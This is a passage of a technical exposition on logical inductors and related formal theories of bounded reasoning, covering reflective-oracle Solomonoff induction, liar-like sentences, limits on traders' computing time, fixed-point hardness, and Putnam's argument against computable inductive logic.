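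*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies prediction alone and obtains a guarantee close to that of a logical inductor. The predictor is again a weighted mixture. The guarantee covers every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts. If the shortest such program for a hypothesis is K bits long, then for every sequence, and after any number of bits, the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed bits is at most 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ times the probability that the predictor assigned to them, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

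This ratio is the wealth, in dollars, of a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets at odds set by the predictor. Before each bit, the bettor divides all their money between the two possible values in proportion to the hypothesis's probabilities. So no such bettor can ever own more than 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ dollars.

A hypothesis with access to the predictor's forecasts can describe part of a sequence without having to describe the rest. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. A hypothesis can predict the even bits with certainty and copy the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones, where it gains nothing, like a trader that abstains on those days. If K + C were 20, the predictor could give the correct even bit a probability of 80 per cent on at most 62 occasions, because each one would multiply the bettor's money by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and 1.25⁶³ is more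 than 2²⁰. As Kusum reports, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern in the even bits.

### Kusum's guarantee and the logical inductor's

Kusum also proves a form of calibration. If each bit has a weight that depends on its forecast, and the total weight is infinite, then the weighted average error converges to zero on every sequence. In a logical inductor, Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

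The difference comes from when the outcomes arrive. Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next, so a bettor always knows how much money it has and can stake a fixed fraction of it. If the average error, outcome minus forecast, exceeded ε infinitely often, a bettor who staked ε/2 times the weight, as a fraction of its money, would grow its money without limit, which the bound rules out. But a trader in a logical inductor may have to wait a very long time before a sentence is settled. In the example with clusters of sentences about digits of π, a predictor who saw each outcome immediately would know the rest of a cluster after its first sentence.

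Kusum's theorem also requires continuity, though indirectly. The weight must be computable from approximations to the forecast, and any function that a program can compute this way is continuous. To decide whether a forecast is below 1/2, a program would have to read more and more digits, and it might never finish if the forecast was exactly 1/2.

In the liar-like sequence, the next bit is 1 exactly when the predictor assigns that outcome a probability below 1/2. As in a logical inductor, the soft groups on either side of 1/2 can have only finite total weight, so the forecasts approach 1/2.

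The oracle also allows a sharp bettor. This bettor is a hypothesis that asks the oracle whether the forecast is greater than 1/2, then predicts 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. It is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class that the predictor competes with. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the bettor's money more than doubles, because it predicts the liar-like bit with certainty while the predictor gives that bit less than an even chance.

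If the forecast were never exactly 1/2 after some day, a version of this hypothesis that tossed a fair coin until that day would gain without limit. Kusum doesn't discuss this case, but it follows that the forecast is exactly 1/2 on infinitely many days, when the oracle may answer at random. The forecast can't stay at 1/2 forever, because a hypothesis that predicted only zeros would then profit, like the steady seller. The jump is harmless here because the bettor learns about the forecast only through the oracle and can't recognise the days on which it is exactly 1/2.

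A logical inductor has stronger guarantees in other respects. Its traders can bet on combinations of sentences that may never be settled, and its prices come to conform to the logical relations between those sentences. Kusum's predictor forecasts a single sequence of bits and eventually receives every bit, but its competitors have no limit on their computing time.

The greatest difference is that Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market, while no program can replace a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues note that another liar-like argument rules out such a program. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. Let D be a program that computes this estimate for the question "does D output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. D flips no coins and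 doesn't consult the oracle, so its output is certain and the oracle must always answer correctly. The true probability of a yes is then 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if D outputs 0, so the estimate is above 1/2 only in the first case. D therefore outputs 0 if it outputs 1, and 1 if it outputs 0, which is a contradiction.

Leike and colleagues construct a reflective oracle that a program can approximate with a series of guesses. The guesses converge to the right probabilities, but the program can't determine when one is close enough to use. A market has to publish prices every day, so its prices must come from a computation that finishes, and a trader with enough time could run that computation too.

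## A trader who computes the market's price in advance

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, so a trader can run a copy of the program that produces them. The liar-like sentence χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.50. On day n, the trader runs the copy until it prints that price. If the price is below 0.50, the trader writes "buy one share of χₙ". Otherwise it writes "sell one share of χₙ".

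Both orders are constant, and therefore continuous, so the grammar allows them. But this trader buys and sells exactly as the jumping trader does, and it makes at least fifty cents on every share. The jump is now in the program that writes the formula, where the continuity requirement doesn't apply, so only a limit on computing time can exclude this trader.

### Provability induction

Provability Induction, a theorem from Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the time the trader would need. If a polynomial-time program writes one theorem for each day, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the program writes one refutable sentence for each day instead, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.

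Only writing down the sentences has to be fast. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, the axioms can prove the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", because they can describe the whole run. The run may take far longer than n days, but the sentence is short, so its price on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

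Suppose a share of the day's theorem costs less than 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process proves the theorem, and then buy again on the next such day. It risks at most a dollar at a time and gains at least ε on each share, so it exploits the market. The full proof replaces the sharp price cutoff with a continuous function of the price.

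Now suppose a polynomial-time program could tell, on each day n, whether the market's price for χₙ is below 0.50. Call the day low if it is and high if it isn't. The program could then write two sequences of sentences:

- aₙ is χₙ on low days and "1 + 1 = 2" on high days.
- bₙ is χₙ on high days and "1 + 1 = 3" on low days.

Every aₙ is a theorem. On a low day χₙ is true, and axioms that can describe computer programs prove it with a proof that follows the market's calculation. They refute every bₙ in the same way.

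If the market were a logical inductor, the price of aₙ would approach 1 and the price of bₙ would approach 0. But on low days aₙ is χₙ, which costs less than 0.50, so there could be only finitely many low days. On high days bₙ costs at least 0.50, so there could be only finitely many high days. This is impossible because there are infinitely many days and each is either low or high. So no market whose prices for these sentences can be computed in polynomial time is a logical inductor.

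The example of the very steep traders showed that some of these prices have too many digits for a polynomial-time program to write out. Here the program only has to find which side of 0.50 the price is on, but even that takes too long.

Letting the program answer "don't know" hardly helps. On days without an answer, let aₙ be "1 + 1 = 2" and bₙ be "1 + 1 = 3". The same reasoning shows that a polynomial-time program that never makes a mistake can answer on only finitely many days. A program that guesses can answer every day, but if it guesses "low" infinitely often, Recurring Unbiasedness implies that the fraction of those guesses that are correct keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half.

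A polynomial-time trader can still compute a day's price later. Suppose the market takes 2ᵐ steps to compute its prices for day m, and a trader may use n³ steps on day n. On day 1,000 the trader has a billion steps, enough to compute the day-29 price but not the day-30 price. It can then tell whether χ₂₉ is true, but so can anyone else with a billion steps. By Provability Induction, the market eventually prices such old liar-like sentences correctly by the time a polynomial-time trader can determine whether they are true.

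### Traders with no time limit

If traders could take as long as they liked, no computable market would withstand all of them, at least when the axioms can describe computer programs. The simulating trader only has to avoid accumulating open bets. On day n it does the following:

1. It runs the deductive process through day n and checks whether its last bet is settled. The process has revealed only finitely many sentences, so the check always finishes.
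2. If the bet is still open, it makes no trade.
3. If the bet is settled, or if there has been no bet yet, it computes the market's price for χₙ and buys or sells one share.

The trader buys only below 0.50 and sells only at 0.50 or above, so an open bet can lose at most fifty cents. Once the deductive process settles the sentence, the trader has gained at least fifty cents. The axioms prove or refute every χₙ, so each bet eventually closes and the trader makes another. Its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market.

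The gains may take a very long time to accumulate. If the deductive process settles χₙ on day 2ⁿ, the trader bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its next bet comes on a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. But the definition of exploitation doesn't depend on speed, and the trader's gains have no upper bound.

The trader needs about as much time as the market and the deductive process take together. So however a market sets its prices, some trader with this much time can exploit it. A logical inductor can exist only because its program takes longer to run than the traders' programs are allowed to. The argument doesn't apply to markets that consult an oracle, because a trader's program can't reproduce their prices.

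### Why the list of traders needs clocks

The construction of a logical inductor gives a second reason for a time limit. Its list of traders pairs each program with a polynomial that limits how long the program can run.

Without clocks, the list would have to contain exactly the programs that write a valid strategy every day, however long they take. No program can produce that list. If one could, we could build a new trader that runs the nth program on the list on day n and copies its strategy, but orders one more share of "1 + 1 = 2". The new trader always finishes, so it must be on the list, say in position k. On day k it would have to order one more share than it does, which is impossible.

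Listing every program instead, including those that never finish, would prevent MarketMaker from ever starting, because it needs the whole combined strategy first and even one unfinished strategy would leave that incomplete. No general procedure can identify the programs that will never finish.

To set its prices, the market would run the simulating trader's program, which would run a copy of the market, which would run another copy of the trader's program, and so on without end.

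The trader's time limit stops the regress. Suppose the trader's polynomial allows it p steps today, and its program would need T steps to finish. Within those T steps, the program has to run a copy of the market, which in turn runs the trader's program until it finishes or reaches p steps. So T must be greater than the smaller of T and p, which is possible only if T is greater than p. The trader therefore runs out of time before it learns the price, and it makes no trade.

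### How long a logical inductor takes

Provability Induction implies only that a logical inductor takes more than polynomial time. The very steep traders give a larger lower bound for any market that writes its prices as fractions. With n lines of repeated squaring, they forced denominators of at least 2ⁿ binary digits on infinitely many days. A polynomial-time program can also write n² or n³ lines, which forces denominators of at least about 2^(n²) or 2^(n³) digits on infinitely many days, and the market needs at least that many steps to write them.

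These are lower bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their own algorithm. They explain that it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries rational numbers, and that they chose their definitions for clarity, not efficiency. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They expect a trade-off between a market's running time and how fast its prices converge, and leave the details as an open problem.

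They do prove one limit on that speed, which holds for every logical inductor whose axioms can describe computer programs. No program can calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ is sure to stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. If a program could, one could decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

- One search looks for a proof of φ.
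- The other looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the calculated one, on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ isn't a theorem, the second search succeeds, because another theorem in "Logical Induction" shows that φ's price converges to a number below 1. Running both searches would therefore always reveal whether φ is a theorem, but no program can decide this for every sentence, given such axioms.

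A logical inductor thus becomes confident of every theorem, but nobody can calculate in general how long that will take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists related shortcomings of the theory, which gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks and no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do.

### The cost of finding a fixed point

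Besides running the traders' programs, the market must find prices at which their combined strategy earns almost nothing. This is fairly easy for one sentence. If the strategy buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1, the market maker can try 0.50, keep the half of the interval in which the strategy switches from buying to selling, and repeat. Ten halvings locate a price at which the strategy neither buys nor sells, to within 0.001.

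With many sentences, this method fails because changing one price can alter the orders for all the others. MarketMaker's search through possible price lists can be very long. Ten sentences priced in whole cents have about 1.1 × 10²⁰ possible lists, and MarketMaker may have to check 1,024 combinations of truth values for each one.

A faster method may not exist in general. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, study a forecaster who must be weakly calibrated for events with d possible outcomes. The calibration test uses continuous weights with precision ε, and a smaller ε distinguishes more finely between forecasts. If an algorithm could always reduce the calibration error to some fixed power of ε in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, then a randomised algorithm could find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium,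 neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

This would make every problem in the class PPAD solvable by a fast randomised algorithm, since all of them reduce to finding such equilibria. Computer scientists widely believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

Hazan and Kakade turn a calibrated forecaster into a method for solving games:

1. In each round, the forecaster announces probabilities for the moves of both players.
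2. Each player replies to the forecast of the other's move. A player's best reply can jump when the forecast changes slightly, so the method averages the best replies to many nearby forecasts. The averaged reply is continuous.
3. A random draw from these replies decides the actual moves, which the forecaster then sees.
4. After many rounds, the method picks a round at random, moves its forecast to a nearby point on a grid, and returns the players' replies to it.

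If the forecasts are calibrated, they must on average be close to the replies they provoke. A forecast that equals the replies to it is a fixed point, and those replies form an approximate equilibrium. With enough rounds and a small enough ε, the method finds such an equilibrium with probability greater than one half. Hazan and Kakade suggest that calibration may be hard because finding fixed points is hard.

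MarketMaker has this difficulty because a trader can make it solve fixed-point problems. Let G be a continuous map from lists of m prices to lists of m prices, written in the grammar. At prices v, let the trader order t = Gⱼ(v) − vⱼ shares of the jth sentence. If t is positive, it is at most 1 − vⱼ, because Gⱼ(v) is at most 1, so the trader makes at least t² if the sentence is true. If t is negative, its size is at most vⱼ, and the trader makes at least t² if the sentence is false.

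In the world where every bet succeeds, the trader's profit is at least the sum of the squared orders. On day n, MarketMaker accepts only prices at which this profit is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Each price vⱼ must then be within 2^(−n/2) of Gⱼ(v), the value that G assigns to it. On day 20, for example, the difference is less than 0.001.

In Matching Pennies, where the first player wins if the choices match, let the prices a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Let s be a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0.40 to 0.60. The first player's smoothed best reply is s(b), and the second's is 1 − s(a). If a trader orders s(b) − a shares of one sentence and 1 − s(a) − b shares of another, both orders are zero only when a and b are both 0.50. If there are no other traders, MarketMaker has to find the game's equilibrium to set its prices.

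The grammar can also express maps for larger games, such as the one John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. A version of MarketMaker that ran quickly for every strategy would therefore find approximate equilibria quickly. This doesn't prove that every logical inductor needs as much computation, since the criterion doesn't require a particular method for finding prices. The lower bounds from the liar-like sentences apply to every logical inductor, and they don't depend on an unproved assumption about PPAD.

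### An agent that tests advice

A reasoner can avoid searching for fixed points if it makes decisions instead of publishing prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that in each round chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses replace traders, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The class of hypotheses might contain, for example, every hypothesis computable in a number of steps proportional to g(t) in round t, for some chosen function g.

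The agent has to meet two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test that hypothesis by following its recommendations and find evidence against it. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The theory's counterpart to the liar-like sentence is a choice between two options. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this round and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the second option always gets 0. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 1 fails every test, so the agent can reject it. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always accurate, so the agent's estimate can be below 1/2 in only finitely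 many rounds. To earn that much on average, the agent must choose the first option in almost every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing time can meet their standard, but their definitions imply that such an agent needs more time than the hypotheses have. Suppose a hypothesis could run the agent's program within its own time limit, recommend the option the agent won't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this advice, so it could never test it, and it would have to raise its own estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. In the example above its rewards are never more than 1/2, so its estimates would be too high.

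### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Roughly, Putnam took any computable rule that gives a probability for the next event in a sequence, and described a sequence in which the event happens exactly when the rule gives it a low probability. Because the rule is computable, the sequence is too. Some program therefore predicts every event correctly, but the rule's predictions never become accurate.

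The liar-like sentences form such a sequence for the market. A logical inductor never learns to predict them on their own day, even though a slower program could predict them all. The criterion allows this because it requires the market to learn only the patterns that polynomial-time programs can exploit. Putnam's argument rules out a computable method that learns every computable pattern, but not one that learns every pattern in a smaller class by running for longer than that class allows.

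Putnam also required an inductive logic to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and treat computability as the ideal for the second. They consider probabilities that respect provability. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic gets probability 1, and if arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. They prove that no program can compute such probabilities, or even approximate them to arbitrary accuracy.

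No program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic to any desired accuracy. If one could, it could go through the sentences one by one and accept either the sentence or its negation, always keeping a positive probability that everything accepted so far is true. At least one choice is always possible, and the program could find it by computing both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero. The accepted sentences would form a consistent theory that includes arithmetic and decides every sentence in its language, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that no program can list such a theory.

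This proof rules out any single set of computable probabilities that respects all of arithmetic at once, and it doesn't involve traders or sentences about prices. A logical inductor's prices on a given day can be computable because they don't have to respect all of arithmetic. The limits of its prices do respect provability, so a program can't compute them and can only approach them by running the market for more and more days.

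Mercier and colleagues show that there are probabilities of this kind, which a program can approach but not compute. They find these probabilities unsatisfying because nobody can tell at any finite stage how close the approximation is. A logical inductor has the same weakness, since no program can calculate when its prices for theorems will be close to 1.

Mercier and colleagues would prefer computable probabilities that learn logic gradually, and suggest defining them over "impossible worlds", whose sentences need not be consistent. They don't discuss logical induction, but its plausible worlds fit this description, because a plausible world can make a theorem of arithmetic false until the deductive process rules that world out.

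## Traders with less computing time or less access to prices

A market needs more computing time than its traders, so a stricter limit on the traders allows a faster market. Garrabrant and colleagues expect such a market to be "dumber" as well. The properties it loses depend on which traders the limit removes, because the proof of each of their theorems relies on a particular trader.

### What the construction needs from its list

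For its list of traders, the construction requires only a program that, given any two numbers k and n, always finishes and outputs trader k's strategy for day n in the grammar.

The program has to finish because MarketMaker needs the day's whole combined strategy. The grammar keeps that strategy continuous and also lets a program calculate an upper bound on the size of every order before any prices exist, as TradingFirm requires. Prices and safe reciprocals are at most 1, and a sum or product can be bounded by adding or multiplying the bounds on its parts.

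The market's program computes Budgeter's reduced copies and TradingFirm's weighted sum, and it has no time limit, so neither has to be on the list of traders. The traders on the list can also be slow, as long as they all finish computing their trades.

The construction turns any such list of traders into a computable market that no trader on the list exploits. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, for example, uses a larger list, and the result is still a logical inductor because that list includes every polynomial-time trader. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* points out that no trader in a smaller class exploits a logical inductor either. A stricter limit on traders therefore never disqualifies a market, but it may admit markets that the original criterion rejects.

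Garrabrant and colleagues give an intuitive reason why their criterion produces good reasoning. If prices failed to reflect a pattern that some polynomial-time method can identify, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. For any other list of traders, prices will reflect a pattern if every lasting failure to do so would let some trader on the list exploit the market. One can check whether a theorem still holds by seeing whether the list contains the trader used in its proof, for every sentence and every margin of error. If it doesn't, that proof no longer works, though another trader on the list may still be enough to prove the theorem.

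### The trader behind the convergence theorem

The convergence theorem makes a good test case because its trader is simple. Suppose the price of φ never converges. Then there are rational numbers p and ε such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. If x is today's price and H is the number of shares the trader already holds, it orders

(1 − H) · (soft threshold for "x is below p − ε/2") − H · (soft threshold for "x is above p + ε/2"),

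where both soft thresholds have width ε/2. With p = 0.50 and ε = 0.10, this is the trader from the earlier example, which starts buying below 0.45 and starts selling above 0.55.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain what could go wrong without the factors 1 − H and H. Suppose a trader buys one share each day the price is low and sells them all when it rises. If the price repeatedly falls to 0.40 and then rises to 0.60, staying low for 10 days the first time, 100 the second and 1,000 the third, the first two batches earn $2 and $20. The third costs $400 before the trader sells any of it, so if φ is false, the trader's holdings are worth −$378 at that point. Each later batch is ten times larger, so the possible losses have no limit, and the trader doesn't exploit the market even though every batch ends in profit.

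With the limit of one share, the proof goes as follows.

1. Let Tᵢ be the order on day i and xᵢ the price. After day n, the trader's cash is −(T₁x₁ + … + Tₙxₙ). Because the orders add up to H, this equals the sum of all the terms Tᵢ(p − xᵢ), minus pH.
2. The trader buys only when xᵢ is below p − ε/2 and sells only when it is above p + ε/2. In both cases Tᵢ(p − xᵢ) is at least ε/2 for each share traded.
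3. Since H is at most 1, the trader's cash is at least −p plus ε/2 times the total number of shares it has traded.
4. Whenever the price is below p − ε, the trader buys 1 − H shares and so ends up with one whole share. Whenever the price is above p + ε, it sells everything. Both happen infinitely often, so the total number of shares traded is infinite.
5. The shares it holds are never worth less than zero. Its holdings and cash together are therefore never worth less than −p, and their value grows without limit.

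With p = 0.50 and ε = 0.10, the trader can't have a net loss after five full swings. The argument holds in every world, plausible or not. It doesn't use the deductive process, so it also applies to sentences that the process never settles.

Because H depends on earlier prices, the formula for day n has to recompute it from the first day rather than include it as a fixed number. This takes three lines for each day, and Garrabrant and colleagues count a total of 3n + 2 lines, or 3,002 on day 1,000. Each line has a fixed length apart from the day numbers, which slowly get longer, so the program writes roughly n log n symbols. The trader needs today's price for its soft thresholds and the earlier prices for H.

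### A limit of about n² steps

Suppose each trader's program may take at most c · n² steps on day n, where c is a whole number that may differ between traders. A program can list these traders in the same way as the polynomial-time ones, with c · n² as the time limit. The convergence theorem still holds, because n log n grows more slowly than n².

Provability Induction does not fully hold when traders have less computing time. Let θₙ be the sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" with 2n³ ones. These sentences are all theorems, and a program can write the nth in about n³ steps. Suppose the list of traders allows trader k at most k · n² steps on day n. Only traders 1 to n are active that day, so each has at most n³ steps, which is too few to write θₙ, with its almost 4n³ symbols. Since nobody trades θₙ on day n, MarketMaker gives it a price of zero that day, and this happens for every n.

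The theorem still holds for sentences that a program can write in about n steps each. To keep its open bets within one share, the trader has to refer to its old orders, and writing out the first n sentences takes about n² steps. The trader must also find out which bets are closed. The check that Garrabrant and colleagues use may take about n² steps for a single bet, which is too slow here. A faster method is to run one search through the deductive process for n steps. If the search settles a bet at step k, the trader closes that bet on day k. The trader can then use the same run to tell which bets were open on every earlier day.

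A short sentence can also be too hard for the smaller class of traders. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 on input n after n³ steps. A polynomial-time trader can run it and learn the answer on day n, so a logical inductor's price for "the output on n is 1" becomes close to 1 or 0, whichever is right. A trader limited to n² steps can't finish running it. If all traders have this limit and the outputs look like coin tosses to them, the price approaches 0.50 instead.

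This price follows from the theorem Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies. The theorem applies to sequences of sentences in which every weighting available to the traders, if its total weight is infinite, picks out true sentences with the same frequency p. The price then approaches p. The proof uses a trader that buys whenever the price is too far below p. Its orders are themselves such a weighting, so a fraction p of its shares pay out, which is more than they cost. With fewer traders there are fewer weightings, so more sequences count as pseudorandom. The "dumber" market therefore gives sensible frequencies for sentences that a logical inductor would learn to judge individually.

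The gain in speed is smaller than one might expect, because the very steep traders that force a logical inductor to use enormous denominators need only n lines of repeated squaring, which a program can write in far fewer than n² steps. A market that no n²-step trader can exploit must therefore still use denominators with at least 2ⁿ binary digits on infinitely many days, if it writes its prices as fractions.

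A weaker grammar would remove this obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues mention restricting traders to continuous piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs are made of straight or flat pieces. Without products of prices, a short formula can repeatedly double its steepness but not repeatedly square it, so the same argument requires only polynomially many digits. The convergence theorem would also remain true. The trader in its proof multiplies a soft threshold by 1 − H or H, but it could instead take the smaller of the threshold and that factor. It would still hold between zero and one share, buy or sell everything at the extreme prices, and satisfy each step of the proof.

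### Why polynomial time is convenient

Provability Induction concerns the price of the nth theorem on day n. The choice of day is rather arbitrary, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that it hardly matters when traders have polynomial time. If a program can write the nth sentence in polynomial time, it can also write sentence number 2n, n² or 10n³ + 3 on day n. For example, if writing the mth sentence takes m³ steps, writing sentence number n² takes n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. Provability Induction therefore applies to these faster sequences too, so the price of the n²th theorem on day n also approaches 1.

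Under a limit of about n² steps, a trader can move from sentence n to sentence 2n, because this only multiplies a running time of n² by four, and a larger constant c allows for that. Moving to sentence n² raises the running time to n⁴, which is over the limit. A guarantee about the nth sentence on day n therefore need not extend to the n²th sentence.

With the smaller class of traders, the market still learns the pattern, but later. The theorems θₙ are too long for n²-step traders to write out on day n, but by day n² those traders have a multiple of n⁴ steps. One such trader trades only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, buying θₙ on day n² if it is underpriced. To keep track of its bets, it has to write out the first n sentences, which have about n⁴ symbols in total and so fit within that limit. The price of θₙ on day n² therefore approaches 1, even in the market that gives it a price of zero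 on day n.

Polynomial time is also convenient because a proof can combine steps without estimating exactly how long each one takes. A program can generate n sentences, check n old bets and rebuild n old orders, and still finish in polynomial time. If the limit were n² steps, the proof would need a separate estimate for each task, and the result could depend on the type of computer. Some computations that take about n steps on a Turing machine with two tapes take about n² on a machine with one, but both running times are polynomial.

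### A finite list of traders

Suppose the list contains only the convergence trader for φ with p = 0.50 and ε = 0.10. The market can then switch between 0.46 and 0.54 forever, since the trader does nothing at those prices. Adding any finite number of convergence traders with other values of p and ε still allows the price to oscillate forever. If the price swings by less than the smallest ε, no trader on the list both buys and sells. A trader that only buys ends up with at most one share, so its gains are limited.

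The theorem still holds with a better choice of trader, because a single efficiently computable trader is enough to make every price converge. This trader follows the convergence strategies for all combinations of a sentence, a p and an ε. It numbers the strategies, starts strategy k on day k, and multiplies that strategy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ. Each strategy can lose at most one dollar before this reduction, so the trader can lose at most one dollar in total. If the price of any sentence fails to converge, one of the strategies gains without limit, and so does the trader. On day n the trader follows n strategies of at most 3n + 2 lines each, which a program can write in polynomial time.

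A single trader can combine all the strategies needed for convergence, because a program can list them and write each one quickly. Provability Induction is harder, since it needs a strategy for every polynomial-time sequence of theorems and every ε. For any one sequence, a single trader can still combine the strategies for every ε, because each keeps at most one share in open bets. Even if the trader used only the strategy for ε = 0.05, the market would have to price those theorems within about five cents of a dollar.

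No finite list of efficiently computable traders covers every sequence. Each trader's running time has a polynomial limit, and any finite number of traders share one. If they all finish within c · n⁵ steps on day n, they can't write the sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" with 2n⁶ ones on any day after day c. MarketMaker then gives that day's sentence a price of zero. TradingFirm combines every efficiently computable trader into one, but no single polynomial limits its running time.

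### Orders that ignore prices

Suppose programs can run in polynomial time again, but can place only orders for fixed amounts, such as "buy one share of φ". These traders still pay the market price, but their orders can't depend on it.

Such traders can make the price of each individual theorem approach 1. Once the deductive process has proved the theorem, the trader buys one share a day. At a price of x, the trader gains 1 − x per share, which is never negative. If the trader doesn't exploit the market, these gains must have a finite sum, so x approaches 1. Selling a share of a refutable sentence every day forces its price to 0 in the same way.

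If traders can't see today's prices, the proof of the convergence theorem no longer works, because it uses a trader that must know whether today's price is low or high. The theorem itself also appears to be false in this case. The apparent counterexample uses a language in which φ is the only basic sentence, and a deductive process that never settles φ. Each day, a coin toss sets the price x of φ at 0.40 or 0.60. The market prices "not φ" at 1 − x and gives every other combination the price that logic requires. Any order then amounts to buying or selling some number of shares of φ.

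If a trader orders t shares at price x, it makes t(1 − x) if φ is true and −tx if φ is false, which averages to t(0.50 − x). This average is a gain or a loss of 0.1t, depending on the toss. If the trader exploited the market, the running total of these averages would have a lower bound but no upper bound. But its orders are fixed in advance, so with probability 1 a total with no upper bound has no lower bound either. Each such trader therefore fails to exploit the market with probability 1, and because there are only countably many programs, with probability 1 they all fail.

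To keep its prices computable, the market could replace the coin tosses with distant digits of π, setting the price at 0.40 for an even digit and 0.60 for an odd one. The example then depends on the assumption that efficient programs can't tell these digits from coin tosses.

Suppose a coin toss sets each day's price at 0.40 or 0.60. Old prices wouldn't help the traders, because earlier tosses don't reveal today's. But a trader that can respond to today's price can buy at 0.40, sell at 0.60, and gain twenty cents on each swing. The convergence theorem therefore depends on access to the current price, and that access is also what makes continuity necessary.

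The law for adding probabilities requires that if φ and ψ can't both be true, a share of "φ or ψ" costs as much as a share of φ plus a share of ψ. One trader buys "φ or ψ" every day and sells φ and ψ, and a second does the reverse. Neither order depends on prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues' proof relies on convergence to ensure that the pricing error eventually keeps the same sign. If the sign kept changing unpredictably, each trader would win on some days and lose on others. Traders without access to prices can enforce this law in the limit if the prices converge, but they can't make the prices converge.

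Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a form of access between these two extremes. Traders could draw a random truth value for a sentence, which would be "true" with a probability equal to the sentence's price, but they wouldn't see the price itself. In the coin-toss market, a trader with no shares could buy one whenever it drew "false", and a trader with one share could sell it whenever it drew "true". It would draw "false" more often when the price was 0.40, so it would buy at 48 cents on average and sell at 52. The average profit of four cents per share would add up without limit, and this trader would almost surely exploit the market.

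Random draws also make a trader's average order continuous in the price. Suppose each draw returns "true" with probability equal to the price x. A trader that buys one share after "false" and sells one after "true" then orders 1 − 2x shares on average. With any fixed number of draws, the average order is a polynomial in x, so it can't jump at a particular price.

### The traders that the main theorems need

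The table gives the smallest class considered here for several theorems. "No prices" means that the orders are fixed numbers.

| Theorem | Trader in the proof | Prices its orders use | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of each theorem approaches 1 | Buys one share a day once the sentence is settled | None | n² steps, no prices |
| The prices of φ and "not not φ" approach each other | Buys the cheaper and sells the other, in proportion to the gap | Today's | n² steps |
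| Convergence | Buys low and sells high, holding at most one share | Today's and earlier | n² steps |
| Paradox Resistance | Bets on liar-like sentences through soft thresholds, with at most one share in open bets | Today's and earlier | n² steps |
| Provability Induction | Buys underpriced theorems, with the same limit | Today's and earlier | Polynomial time; n² steps if each sentence takes about n |
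| Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies | Buys below the frequency p or sells above it, with the same limit | Today's and earlier | As for Provability Induction |
| Learning Exclusive-Exhaustive Relationships | Buys or sells a share of every sentence in a group, with a limit on open bets | Today's and earlier | As for Provability Induction |
| Non-Dogmatism | Buys one share at each of the prices 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | Today's and earlier | Polynomial time as written; n² steps if shortened |

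The theorem "Learning Exclusive-Exhaustive Relationships" covers groups of sentences of which exactly one is true. For the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n must add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if nobody can yet predict which output is right. If they add up to 0.90, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of 90 cents and eventually receive a dollar.

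Non-Dogmatism is the theorem that a price can't converge to 0 unless the axioms refute the sentence, or to 1 unless they prove it. The proof uses a trader that spends at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so it never spends more than a dollar in total. If the price falls towards 0, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares, and if the axioms don't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world where each share is worth a dollar.

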